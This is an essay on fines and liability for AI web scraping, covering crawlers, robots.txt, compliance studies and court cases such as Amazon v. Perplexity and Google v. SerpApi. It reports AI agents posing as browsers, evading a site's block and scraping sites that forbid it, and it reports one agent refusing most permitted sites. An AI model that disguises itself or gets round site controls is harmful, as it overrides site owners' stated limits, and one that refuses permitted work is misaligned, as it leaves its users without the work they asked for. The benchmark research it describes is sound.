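# Fines and liability for AI web scraping, and why they are hard to enforce across borders

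## AI crawlers and how a website tells them to stay out

Web scraping is the copying of data from web pages by a program. Search engines have depended on it since the 1990s, and price-comparison sites and market researchers use it too. AI companies now scrape on a very large scale because language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) are trained on enormous quantities of text, and the web is the obvious source. Many website owners object, either because they want payment or because they expect to lose readers to chatbots trained on their articles. Some have sued, and regulators have imposed fines. Whether lawsuits and fines can deter a scraper, particularly one in another country, depends partly on what the scraper did and what notice the website had given beforehand.

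### How a crawler works

A crawler is a program that collects web pages. It starts with a list of web addresses and requests the page at one of them. The request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. When the server returns the page, the crawler stores a copy, adds the page's links to its list and moves on to the next address. Many machines doing this at once can cover a good part of the public web.

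The user-agent string is weak identification because the sender writes it. OpenAI's published sample for its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, begins with the text an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac would send and gives the crawler's name only at the end. Without that ending, the request would look like a person's. OpenAI also publishes the network addresses its crawlers use, so a site can check that a request using the OAI-SearchBot name came from OpenAI, but this doesn't help against an operator who leaves the name out.

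AI companies fetch web pages for three purposes, and OpenAI runs a separate program for each. GPTBot gathers pages that OpenAI may use to train future models. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for a search index, a stored catalogue that ChatGPT can use to find and link to sources. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question that calls for it. A site can block one of these programs while allowing another.

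Other companies do not always offer that choice. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains, classes Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as crawlers used for both search and training (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare announcement, July 2026). A small site that refuses such a crawler to keep its text out of training may also drop out of search results.

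Fetching a page for one user and collecting it for everyone are less distinct than the product names imply. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and xAI (the maker of Grok) on web pages that the researchers had built. In every completed trial through the companies' programming interfaces, a page fetched for one customer also supplied the answer to another customer's question, with no new visit to the site.

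### Asking and blocking

The oldest way to refuse a crawler is a text file called robots.txt, which a site places at a standard address. Two lines are enough to refuse OpenAI's training crawler the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994 and became a published internet specification in 2022. A crawler that follows it reads the file first and skips whatever it forbids. Compliance is voluntary, because the server will still send a forbidden page to any program that requests it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed replacement, notes that robots.txt provides "no server-side enforcement". Whether an operator breaks any law by ignoring the file is disputed.

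A site's terms of service may also prohibit visitors from using bots or from using its content for machine learning. These terms are worded as a contract, but they don't block access, so the page loads even for a visitor who has never opened them.

A login wall withholds the page until the visitor enters an account name and password. This blocks ordinary crawlers, but also casual readers and most search engines. It does not stop a scraper that has opened an account, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) working in a browser where its user is already logged in.

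Websites can also use bot-blocking services, such as Cloudflare and its competitors, which inspect each request before it reaches the site. They check the user-agent string, the reputation of the network address, traces of an automated browser and whether requests arrive faster than a human could make them. If a request appears to come from a bot, they refuse it or set a test such as a CAPTCHA. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would, by default, block training crawlers and user-directed agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its network. Such a rule works best against crawlers that identify themselves. A crawler that poses as a browser, or sends its requests through home internet connections, is much more likely to get in.

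Many sites ask AI crawlers to stay out. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of leading landing pages refuse AI crawlers by name in robots.txt and another 27.2% refuse all bots. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the refusals. Refusing crawlers may reduce a site's traffic. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that they estimated a loss of roughly 7% of weekly traffic within six weeks.

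### Traffic and what it costs

In two of three recent counts, bots accounted for more web traffic than people did. Cloudflare put bots at 57.5% of page requests in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Chang (2026), writing for the security company Thales, gives 53% of all traffic. Fastly, another network company, found 49% (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*). All three firms sell protection against bots, so they benefit when site owners are alarmed. Fastly also claims that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable, but that category includes any harmless bot whose operator can't be verified.

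The bigger problem with these totals is that they include every kind of bot, from search engines to programs that check whether a site is online, and AI crawlers are only a fraction of them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put AI at one visitor in 200 at the start of 2025 and one in 50 by the second quarter. By the fourth quarter, TollBit counted one AI visit for every 31 human ones, Digiday reports. TollBit charges bots for access to publishers' pages, so its market grows with AI traffic. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported that scraper traffic had grown 597% in a year and that training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. There is little doubt that AI traffic is growing, but I would not rely on any one of these percentages, and a court should not either.

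One burden that AI crawlers place on websites is server load. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, serves most human readers from regional caches of popular pages. AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages, which are not in the caches, so those requests go to its main data centres. Wikimedia pays for this traffic and also sells access to heavy users, so it has an interest in the issue. Chen and colleagues, university researchers with no such product, recorded some wasteful behaviour themselves. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests for a single question. It downloaded two-megabyte pages several times but used only the first half megabyte. When the test server reported a temporary failure and asked for a ten-second wait, no company's fetcher waited and then tried again.

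Websites also lose readers to AI summaries. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and on 15% when none did. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of the visits where one appeared. Pew has no commercial stake in the result, but it determined who had seen a summary by re-running recorded searches, so its data may not match exactly what each person saw.

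### Whether crawlers comply

The large training crawlers have a fairly good record of following robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) observed crawlers on test websites and found that seven of them obeyed the file, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Applebot. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers run by smaller operators, 20 never requested it.

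Compliance with robots.txt has weakened for bots that fetch pages on a user's behalf. In the 2024 tests, ChatGPT's assistant requested robots.txt and stayed out when the file disallowed it, although it skipped the file on one unprompted visit. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User from its documentation, which now warns that the rules "may not apply" because a person started the request. Google and Perplexity take the same position. Anthropic states that all its bots follow robots.txt.

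Chen and colleagues checked these positions between September and November 2026. They put a distinct tag in every web address they gave to a service, so they could trace each page request to its sender whatever its user-agent string contained. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never did so in their logs. xAI's fetcher posed as a browser, and because the tags could not be attached to robots.txt itself, the researchers could not attribute any request for that file to xAI. Their test sites also allowed every crawler, so they never observed how a fetcher responds to a ban. That matters less for OpenAI, because a fetcher that does not read the file cannot follow it, but it leaves open whether Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban.

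In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make a respectable argument for the exemption. They hold that a user entitled to read a page should ordinarily be able to send an agent to read it. The argument is somewhat weaker when the company running the agent keeps the copy and uses it to answer other customers.

PPC Land reports that, according to TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that European sites had disallowed, and ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, including those that OpenAI openly says it will make, while a bot that few sites have named has few rules to break.

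*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tests whether an AI agent told to scrape a site will notice that the site forbids it and leave it alone. The study covered 1,895 heavily visited English-language sites. It labelled 1,626 as prohibiting scraping in their terms of service, in robots.txt or in both, and the other 269 had no explicit prohibition. Six agents were told to scrape each site's landing page, using eight wordings of the instruction. Seven ranged from a bare request to a strong legal warning, and the eighth told the agent to ignore the rules. An agent counted as violating a site's policy if it fetched ordinary content from a prohibiting site. The table gives the percentage of prohibiting sites that each agent left alone under four of the wordings, with a comparison group of people.

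| | Bare request | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 41.5 | 85.9 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0 | 16.6 | 85.7 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 11.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0 | 4.7 | 62.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11 | 7.9 | 59.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| People | 48.9 | 57.3 | 65.1 | not tested |

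When GPT-5.2 was given links to the sites' rules, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it still scraped most of the sites. In 69.7% of the violations for which agents gave a reason, they said that robots.txt permitted scraping and did not take the terms into account. The sites are partly responsible, because 1,024 of the 1,626 that prohibited scraping did so only in their terms of service and put no general ban in robots.txt, the file written for machines.

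Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited it, but this is weak evidence of compliance because under the same wording it also refused 98.5% of the sites that prohibited nothing. The 180 human participants each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 sites. Under the bare request, they also held back on 38.9% of the permissive sites, so most of their apparent compliance was general caution.

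Imperial and colleagues do not claim that any of these violations was illegal, and visiting one landing page is very different from copying a whole site for training. They also found, incidentally, that GPT-5.2 retrieved content from 21.6% of the sites through an outside service, such as a page reader. This matters for enforcement because the request that reached the site may not have come from the agent's own address.

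### What the law can order, and what it needs first

If a crawler ignores a site's requests to stay out and gets past its blocks, the site's owner can turn to the law. Civil liability is legal responsibility for harm to another party, who can sue, usually for money. A regulatory fine is money a public authority orders a company to pay for breaking a rule, and it normally goes to the state. Statutory damages are amounts that legislation sets in advance, often as a range, so the party suing doesn't have to prove its actual loss. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, with punishment for anyone who disobeys. By June 2026, New York's legislature had passed a bill on disguised crawlers that would let news publishers seek both damages and an injunction, Tobitt reports.

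All of these remedies act on a person or a company, never on the crawler itself. Enforcement therefore has to get through four steps, and a scraper that escapes at any one of them keeps the data and pays nothing:

1. The crawler's operator must have broken a legal rule, which a line in robots.txt may or may not supply.
2. The site or the regulator must know who the operator is.
3. A court or regulator must have power over that operator.
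4. The operator must actually pay the penalty, or a court must be able to seize assets to cover it.

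## Computer misuse laws applied to crawlers

Computer misuse laws make it an offence to access a computer without permission. Legislatures wrote them to target hackers, but website owners have also invoked them against scrapers, arguing that a scraper uses the site's computer after the owner has refused permission. If courts accepted this argument, ignoring robots.txt or a lawyer's letter demanding that the scraping stop could be a crime. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which allows both criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits.

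### What a site has to prove

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's briefing, lists the five elements of a private claim. The site must show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. had no authorization to do so, or went beyond the authorization it had,
3. obtained information as a result,
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", and
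5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within one year.

A training crawler such as GPTBot meets most of these requirements. Its operator deliberately sends it to collect information, and a protected computer is in practice any computer connected to the internet. The claim usually fails on authorization. A server sends a public page to anyone who requests it, so it is hard to say what permission the crawler lacked. Loss can also be a problem, because one crawler's visits may cost a site very little.

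A site that proves all five elements can recover only its own economic loss, though it can also ask for an injunction. The CFAA has no statutory damages, and the award does not increase with the data's value to the scraper.

### When access is unauthorized

Site owners' best precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks at once. With its users' permission, it accessed their Facebook accounts and had promotional messages sent to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, and Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power's access was unauthorized once it received the letter, even though its users had given permission.

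The same opinion held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Facebook eventually won an injunction and about $80,000, a small sum for a large AI developer.

The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's briefing, summarises the holding that a person exceeds authorized access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down, but left open whether only a technical barrier counts as a gate or whether a contract or written policy could be one too. If a site lets a visitor read a page, it therefore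 cannot invoke the "exceeds" half of the CFAA against that visitor for using the text to train a model.

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* applied the idea to public pages. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, reasoning that a page open to everyone has no barrier to access. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had put the data in that case behind a login.

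In *hiQ*, the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, and decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied to scraping public data. Lawyers often overstate the decision by citing it as a holding that such scraping is lawful under the statute. According to Ropes & Gray, the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction.

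Under the *hiQ* reasoning, a refusal in robots.txt does not count as a barrier to access, because the server still sends the page. A block on one company's network address probably does not count either, if everyone else can read the site. A CAPTCHA that every visitor must pass is harder to classify, and AI crawlers are more likely to encounter a CAPTCHA than a password. Other appeals courts are free to disagree with *hiQ*. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003), the First Circuit suggested that an explicit ban stated on a public website could make access unauthorized. *Van Buren* makes that view harder to defend, although the case did not involve a public web page.

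### Proving $5,000 of loss

The claim in *Ryanair v. Booking* failed over loss rather than authorization. Ryanair sued the owner of the travel site Booking.com in Delaware over automated ticket purchases through a part of the airline's website that required a login. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by inducing a third party to enter that part of the site, and put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000, the statutory minimum. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved that much loss. Its general spending on defences against bots was not enough without evidence that Booking.com's conduct had caused it.

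The statute defines loss as the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, together with revenue lost or costs incurred because service was interrupted. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court read this definition as concerned with technological harm. Losing readers because a chatbot has summarised an article does not fit it. A site visited by dozens of crawlers also has difficulty working out what any one of them cost, especially if some hide their names.

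### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A user can tell it to find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's own account.

In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had misidentified itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused a request in August to make its agents identify themselves. Amazon then put up a technical block, and by Amazon's account, Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours that evaded it.

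Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The California act forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so, and it does not require a minimum loss of $5,000.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if its customers had, which was the logic of *Power Ventures*. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, while Perplexity appealed, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon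 for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. Its decision turned on the route that information takes when the Assistant shops:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction on what to do next on the page.
4. The browser carries out the instruction, and any new request to Amazon comes from the user's computer.

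Perplexity's servers therefore never communicated with Amazon's. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and noted that the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who entered the system. Because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, Amazon's refusal to authorize it made no difference. *Power Ventures* was distinguishable because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. Ropes & Gray point out that the *Power Ventures* court had largely assumed access and focused on authorization.

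The court was also cautious because the CFAA has the same meaning in a civil suit as in a prosecution, and under the rule of lenity judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The court thought Amazon's reading might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. It was unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm, which included the possibility that the Assistant would fail to pick the best product or price.

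The court's reasoning on the federal claim is careful, but it rests on a thin distinction. The court held the user responsible for the access, even though Perplexity had designed the arrangement and its servers directed the browser. The same conclusion is harder to defend on the California claim, because that statute covers causing access as well as accessing. An AI company can respond to the ruling by arranging its product the same way. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, suggested doing so, recommending that operators avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit.

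People can still be held responsible for what software does. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law*, recalls the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, under the CFAA. Like an AI agent, the worm was not a person, but Morris had released it himself, and no user acted as an intermediary between him and the computers it entered.

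A training crawler is closer to the worm than to Comet, because its operator chooses the pages and its operator's machines request them. The operator therefore accesses the site, and for public pages it must rely on *hiQ* rather than on Perplexity's defence. An operator that sends its crawler's traffic through strangers' home internet connections could not easily use that defence either, since the strangers never asked for the pages. The risk is probably greatest for an agent that runs on the AI company's own servers and logs into a customer's account after the site has refused it, which is very close to what Power did.

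The Ninth Circuit left much of this undecided. It ruled on the likely outcome of two claims, based on an early record, and said that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated with the site more directly. Claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as trespass) remained available. According to a footnote, Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

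On 18 August Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon has yet to prove this, but the accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on what those servers did.

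The amended complaint relies on contract law, as Amazon did when it blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, that same week. Muse users saw a notice that unauthorized agents violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Manic (2026) notes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that robots.txt therefore could not help, because Amazon had no user-agent name to put in it.

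### Britain, Germany and China

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader on paper. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The offence can apply even if the site has no password, and the prosecution need not prove any loss. Sending instructions through a user's machine helped Perplexity, but it might not help a company under this Act, because making *any* computer perform a function is enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act gives website owners no right to damages, so a British site that wants compensation has to use another law.

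The difficult point in Britain is whether a website's owner consents to crawling. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails was charged with a different offence under the same Act. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving email, but not to email sent in order to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that the owner of a public website consents to visitors, and that robots.txt limits that consent. If the crawler had read the file, it would be easier to prove that its operator knew the access was unauthorised. But *Lennon* was about flooding a server, and a court might well refuse to extend its reasoning to copying that does not disrupt the site.

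Germany's statute is much narrower. Section 202a of the Criminal Code protects only data specially secured against unauthorised access, and the offender must overcome that security, so the section does not cover ordinary public pages.

China has convicted scrapers under Article 285 of its Criminal Law, which covers illegally obtaining data from a computer system. In 2017 a Beijing court applied it to Shengpin, a Shanghai company that had scraped video data from ByteDance. The scrapers had forged device identifiers, user-agent strings and network addresses to get past ByteDance's checks. The court fined the company 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) and sentenced the people involved to terms of up to a year. ByteDance's own crawler, Bytespider, ignored robots.txt in the 2024 tests, which is different from defeating a server's checks.

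### Should these laws reach further?

There is a decent argument for reading computer misuse laws more broadly. A company that has received a clear refusal, hides its identity and evades a block is hardly acting innocently. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the Perplexity ruling alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks why the law should not back a preference that Amazon had expressed so clearly. Criminal liability might also deter rich developers that can treat an $80,000 judgment as a business expense, because their executives could go to prison.

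Computer misuse statutes do not distinguish AI developers from anyone else. If ignoring a website's stated wishes makes a crawler's access unauthorized, then so is the access of a reader who breaks the terms of service. Goldman likewise objects that people would risk serious liability unless they checked their permission to visit every site they used.

Prosecutors have already brought cases of this kind. Andrew Auernheimer was sentenced to 41 months in prison in 2013 after he and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses from AT&T web pages that had no password and gave them to a journalist. An appeals court reversed the conviction a year later, but only because the government had tried him in the wrong state. In Britain, security consultant Daniel Cuthbert donated to a charity website in 2004, suspected it was fraudulent and tested it by altering the web address. A court convicted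 him under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400.

In 2010, Japanese police arrested a man for running a small crawler he had written to collect new-book listings from the Okazaki city library. The crawler made about one request a second, a lighter load than many AI crawlers put on websites, but a defect in the library's software caused the site to fail. Police held him for about 20 days on suspicion of obstructing the library's business, an offence separate from Japan's unauthorized access law, before prosecutors decided not to charge him.

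Journalists and researchers have particular reason to worry. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, explains that they use scrapers and browser extensions to study online platforms, often through accounts that volunteers have agreed to share. EFF, a digital rights group that also supports Perplexity, reports that developers who only build such tools regularly ask it about their risk under the CFAA. EleutherAI, which signed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), has its own interest in the case because it trains open language models, but that does not make the risk to journalists any smaller.

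A compromise would be to punish only those who evade a block after a personal warning. That would spare ordinary readers, who do not receive cease-and-desist letters, but not researchers, because a company is quite likely to send such letters to people investigating it. In October 2020 Facebook sent one to a New York University team whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to record the political advertisements they saw, and it later disabled the researchers' accounts.

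In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research or for merely breaching a website's terms. The department can withdraw that policy, and the policy does not prevent companies from suing.

On balance the objection is persuasive. Courts should not make it a crime to read a public page that the owner wants to keep from some visitors, even though the CFAA would then cover little of what most AI training crawlers do. Deception by the operator is a better target. Pattison and colleagues want users to be free to send agents in their place, but would still require an agent to identify its purpose and the person who authorized it. A civil rule of that kind could cover a crawler posing as Chrome without treating everyone who ignores a website's terms as a hacker.

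## Claims based on circumvention, contract, server burden and unfair competition

Besides suing under the CFAA, American website owners can sue a scraper for breaking a digital lock on copyrighted work, breaking a contract or interfering with a server. Chinese companies sue each other over scraped data under unfair competition law, which protects data more directly than any American rule does.

### The digital lock rule and its damages

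Congress passed section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to stop people breaking the copy protection on DVDs, e-books and software. The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools or services for doing so.

A measure meets that test if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A newspaper archive's password prompt is an example. The measure doesn't have to be strong; ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that courts have disregarded this. Circumvention includes decrypting the work, or bypassing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority.

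According to ZwillGen, plaintiffs turned to this rule partly because the older theories gave platforms little recourse when somebody scraped public pages. Federal copyright law may also preempt, or displace, state-law claims such as breach of contract. Section 1201 avoids that problem because it is federal. It has no $5,000 threshold, and it lets "any person injured" sue, which appeals to platforms that own little of the writing they host.

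Circumvention claims also attract plaintiffs because a winner can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, multiplied the minimum by Google's count of its queries and got $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). SerpApi used the figure to attack the lawsuit, and no court is likely to order anything close to it. But even one millionth of that sum would be about $7 million, probably more than SerpApi earns in a year.

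### Robots.txt is not a lock

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and added a section 1201 claim. It alleged that GPTBot had scraped its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it.

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025. He wrote that a robots.txt file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can reach the page without supplying anything or going through any process. He also held that disregarding the file's request was not circumvention.

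Ziff Davis then proposed an amended complaint with more damaging allegations. According to the judge's summary, quoted on the blog of Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman, OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured the bot to bypass it. Stein refused the amendment on 18 December. Even on those facts, the file stopped only a bot whose maker had chosen to obey it. The refusal did not affect the main copyright claims, and Ziff Davis would ordinarily have to wait until the case ends to appeal on robots.txt.

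The ruling seems sound on the wording of the statute. However, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that it covers only section 1201 and leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt can support another claim. Goldman still expects scrapers to cite the ruling as a reason to treat robots.txt as legally irrelevant.

### Google v. SerpApi: whose lock is it?

An anti-bot test does require something from the visitor, so it more plausibly counts as a lock. Google launched one, called SearchGuard, in January 2025. When a search comes from a source Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends JavaScript that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing. Software that sends queries in bulk usually fails the test and gets no results.

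SerpApi has about 42 staff and sells Google's search results to other companies. Google sued it in California in December 2025, alleging that it disguised its queries as human ones, and that it solved a challenge once and passed the resulting authorization to browsers that had never solved it.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that this would be circumvention. She also held that Google could sue without owning the copyrights, and that SerpApi could be liable for providing a circumvention service even if it sold no technology. Google still lost on 20 July 2026. As PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains, Google had not alleged that its ordinary results were copyrighted, so its access controls did not protect a copyrighted work on those pages. The judge dismissed that part of the case permanently.

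She let Google try again over Knowledge Panels, the information boxes beside some results, because they may contain licensed images. The phrase "with the authority of the copyright owner" was an obstacle because Google does not own those images. Google had pleaded that it held licences to display them but had given no facts about the licences' terms, and a licence to display an image does not obviously include permission to restrict access to it.

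Rijo (2026) reported in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* that Google filed an amended complaint in August, dropping its theories about Shopping and Maps. According to Novaknown, Google now claimed authority from its Reddit licence, its own privacy policy and two content suppliers that it did not name. The judge rejected all four on 9 November and gave Google until 30 November to amend once more. Schwartz (2026) explained in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the dismissal would become final if Google missed the deadline, but stressed that the judge did not find SerpApi's scraping lawful.

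To win, Google has to argue that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work, which is an awkward argument for a company that built its business on crawling. The missing authority is partly a problem of how licences are drafted. RightsTech's *The API Hole* suggests that rights holders may start writing express permission for anti-scraping measures into their licences. A future version of Google's claim over licensed images could then succeed, but ordinary links and facts would remain outside section 1201.

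### Reddit v. SerpApi: scraping through an intermediary

Reddit's New York lawsuit, filed in October 2025, concerns the same SearchGuard system. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, which shows snippets of them in search results. SerpApi allegedly gets past SearchGuard to collect those results, and Perplexity uses SerpApi's service to put Reddit content into its answers, so it can get the posts without sending a crawler to Reddit. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. The suit also named two other suppliers, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

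On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the section 1201 claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, sets out his reasoning. He rejected SerpApi's argument that a measure cannot control access to something any human can read, comparing SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a front door only for residents. He also thought at least some multi-sentence snippets were creative enough for copyright, unlike a name or a slogan.

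Perplexity argued that it had only bought scraped data. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that the company complained of a "daisy chain" between itself and the alleged wrongdoing. The judge held that Reddit had plausibly alleged direct circumvention, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself. Hiring a scraper may therefore not protect an AI developer that directs the scraping. A developer that buys a finished dataset, with no say in how the seller collected it, would have a better defence.

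The two courts also disagreed about the copyright owners' permission. Engelmayer thought it plausible that Reddit, through its user agreement and its contract with Google, had authorized SearchGuard. In his view, a copyright owner need only permit access controls in general, not approve the particular one. Gonzalez Rogers later held that Google's account of its Reddit licence did not show that the owners had given permission. Both judges were deciding whether a complaint could proceed, so neither has ruled on the evidence.

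Reddit's argument is much stronger for the tens of thousands of posts it wrote itself than for the billions its users wrote. Users keep ownership of their posts, and *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) quotes SerpApi's point that Reddit tells users in its privacy policy that they are sharing information publicly and freely. That is hard to read as an instruction from users to restrict access to their posts.

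SerpApi filed its answer on 28 August with antitrust counterclaims. It alleges that since July 2024 Reddit has given Google a robots.txt file that allows crawling and every other search engine one that forbids it. SearchGuard did not exist for the first six months of that period, and Reddit's lawyer conceded in court that Reddit was not bringing DMCA claims for 2024. The litigation was still going in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up on having Proskauer represent it because the firm had previously represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

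A section 1201 plaintiff has its best chance if it owns the text or images, or has the owner's written authority, and puts them behind a test that unrecognised bots have to pass. It also needs evidence that the defendant defeated the test. A newspaper with a working CAPTCHA could meet those conditions fairly easily, but a site that relies on robots.txt cannot.

Courts disagree about whether a circumvention claim under section 1201 requires a link to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking an access control is unlawful whether or not infringement follows. The Federal Circuit had required a link in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Under that approach, an AI developer whose copying was fair use might escape the section 1201 claim as well. Engelmayer did not have to choose between the two approaches, because he found that Reddit had alleged a sufficient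 link.

### When terms of service bind a scraper

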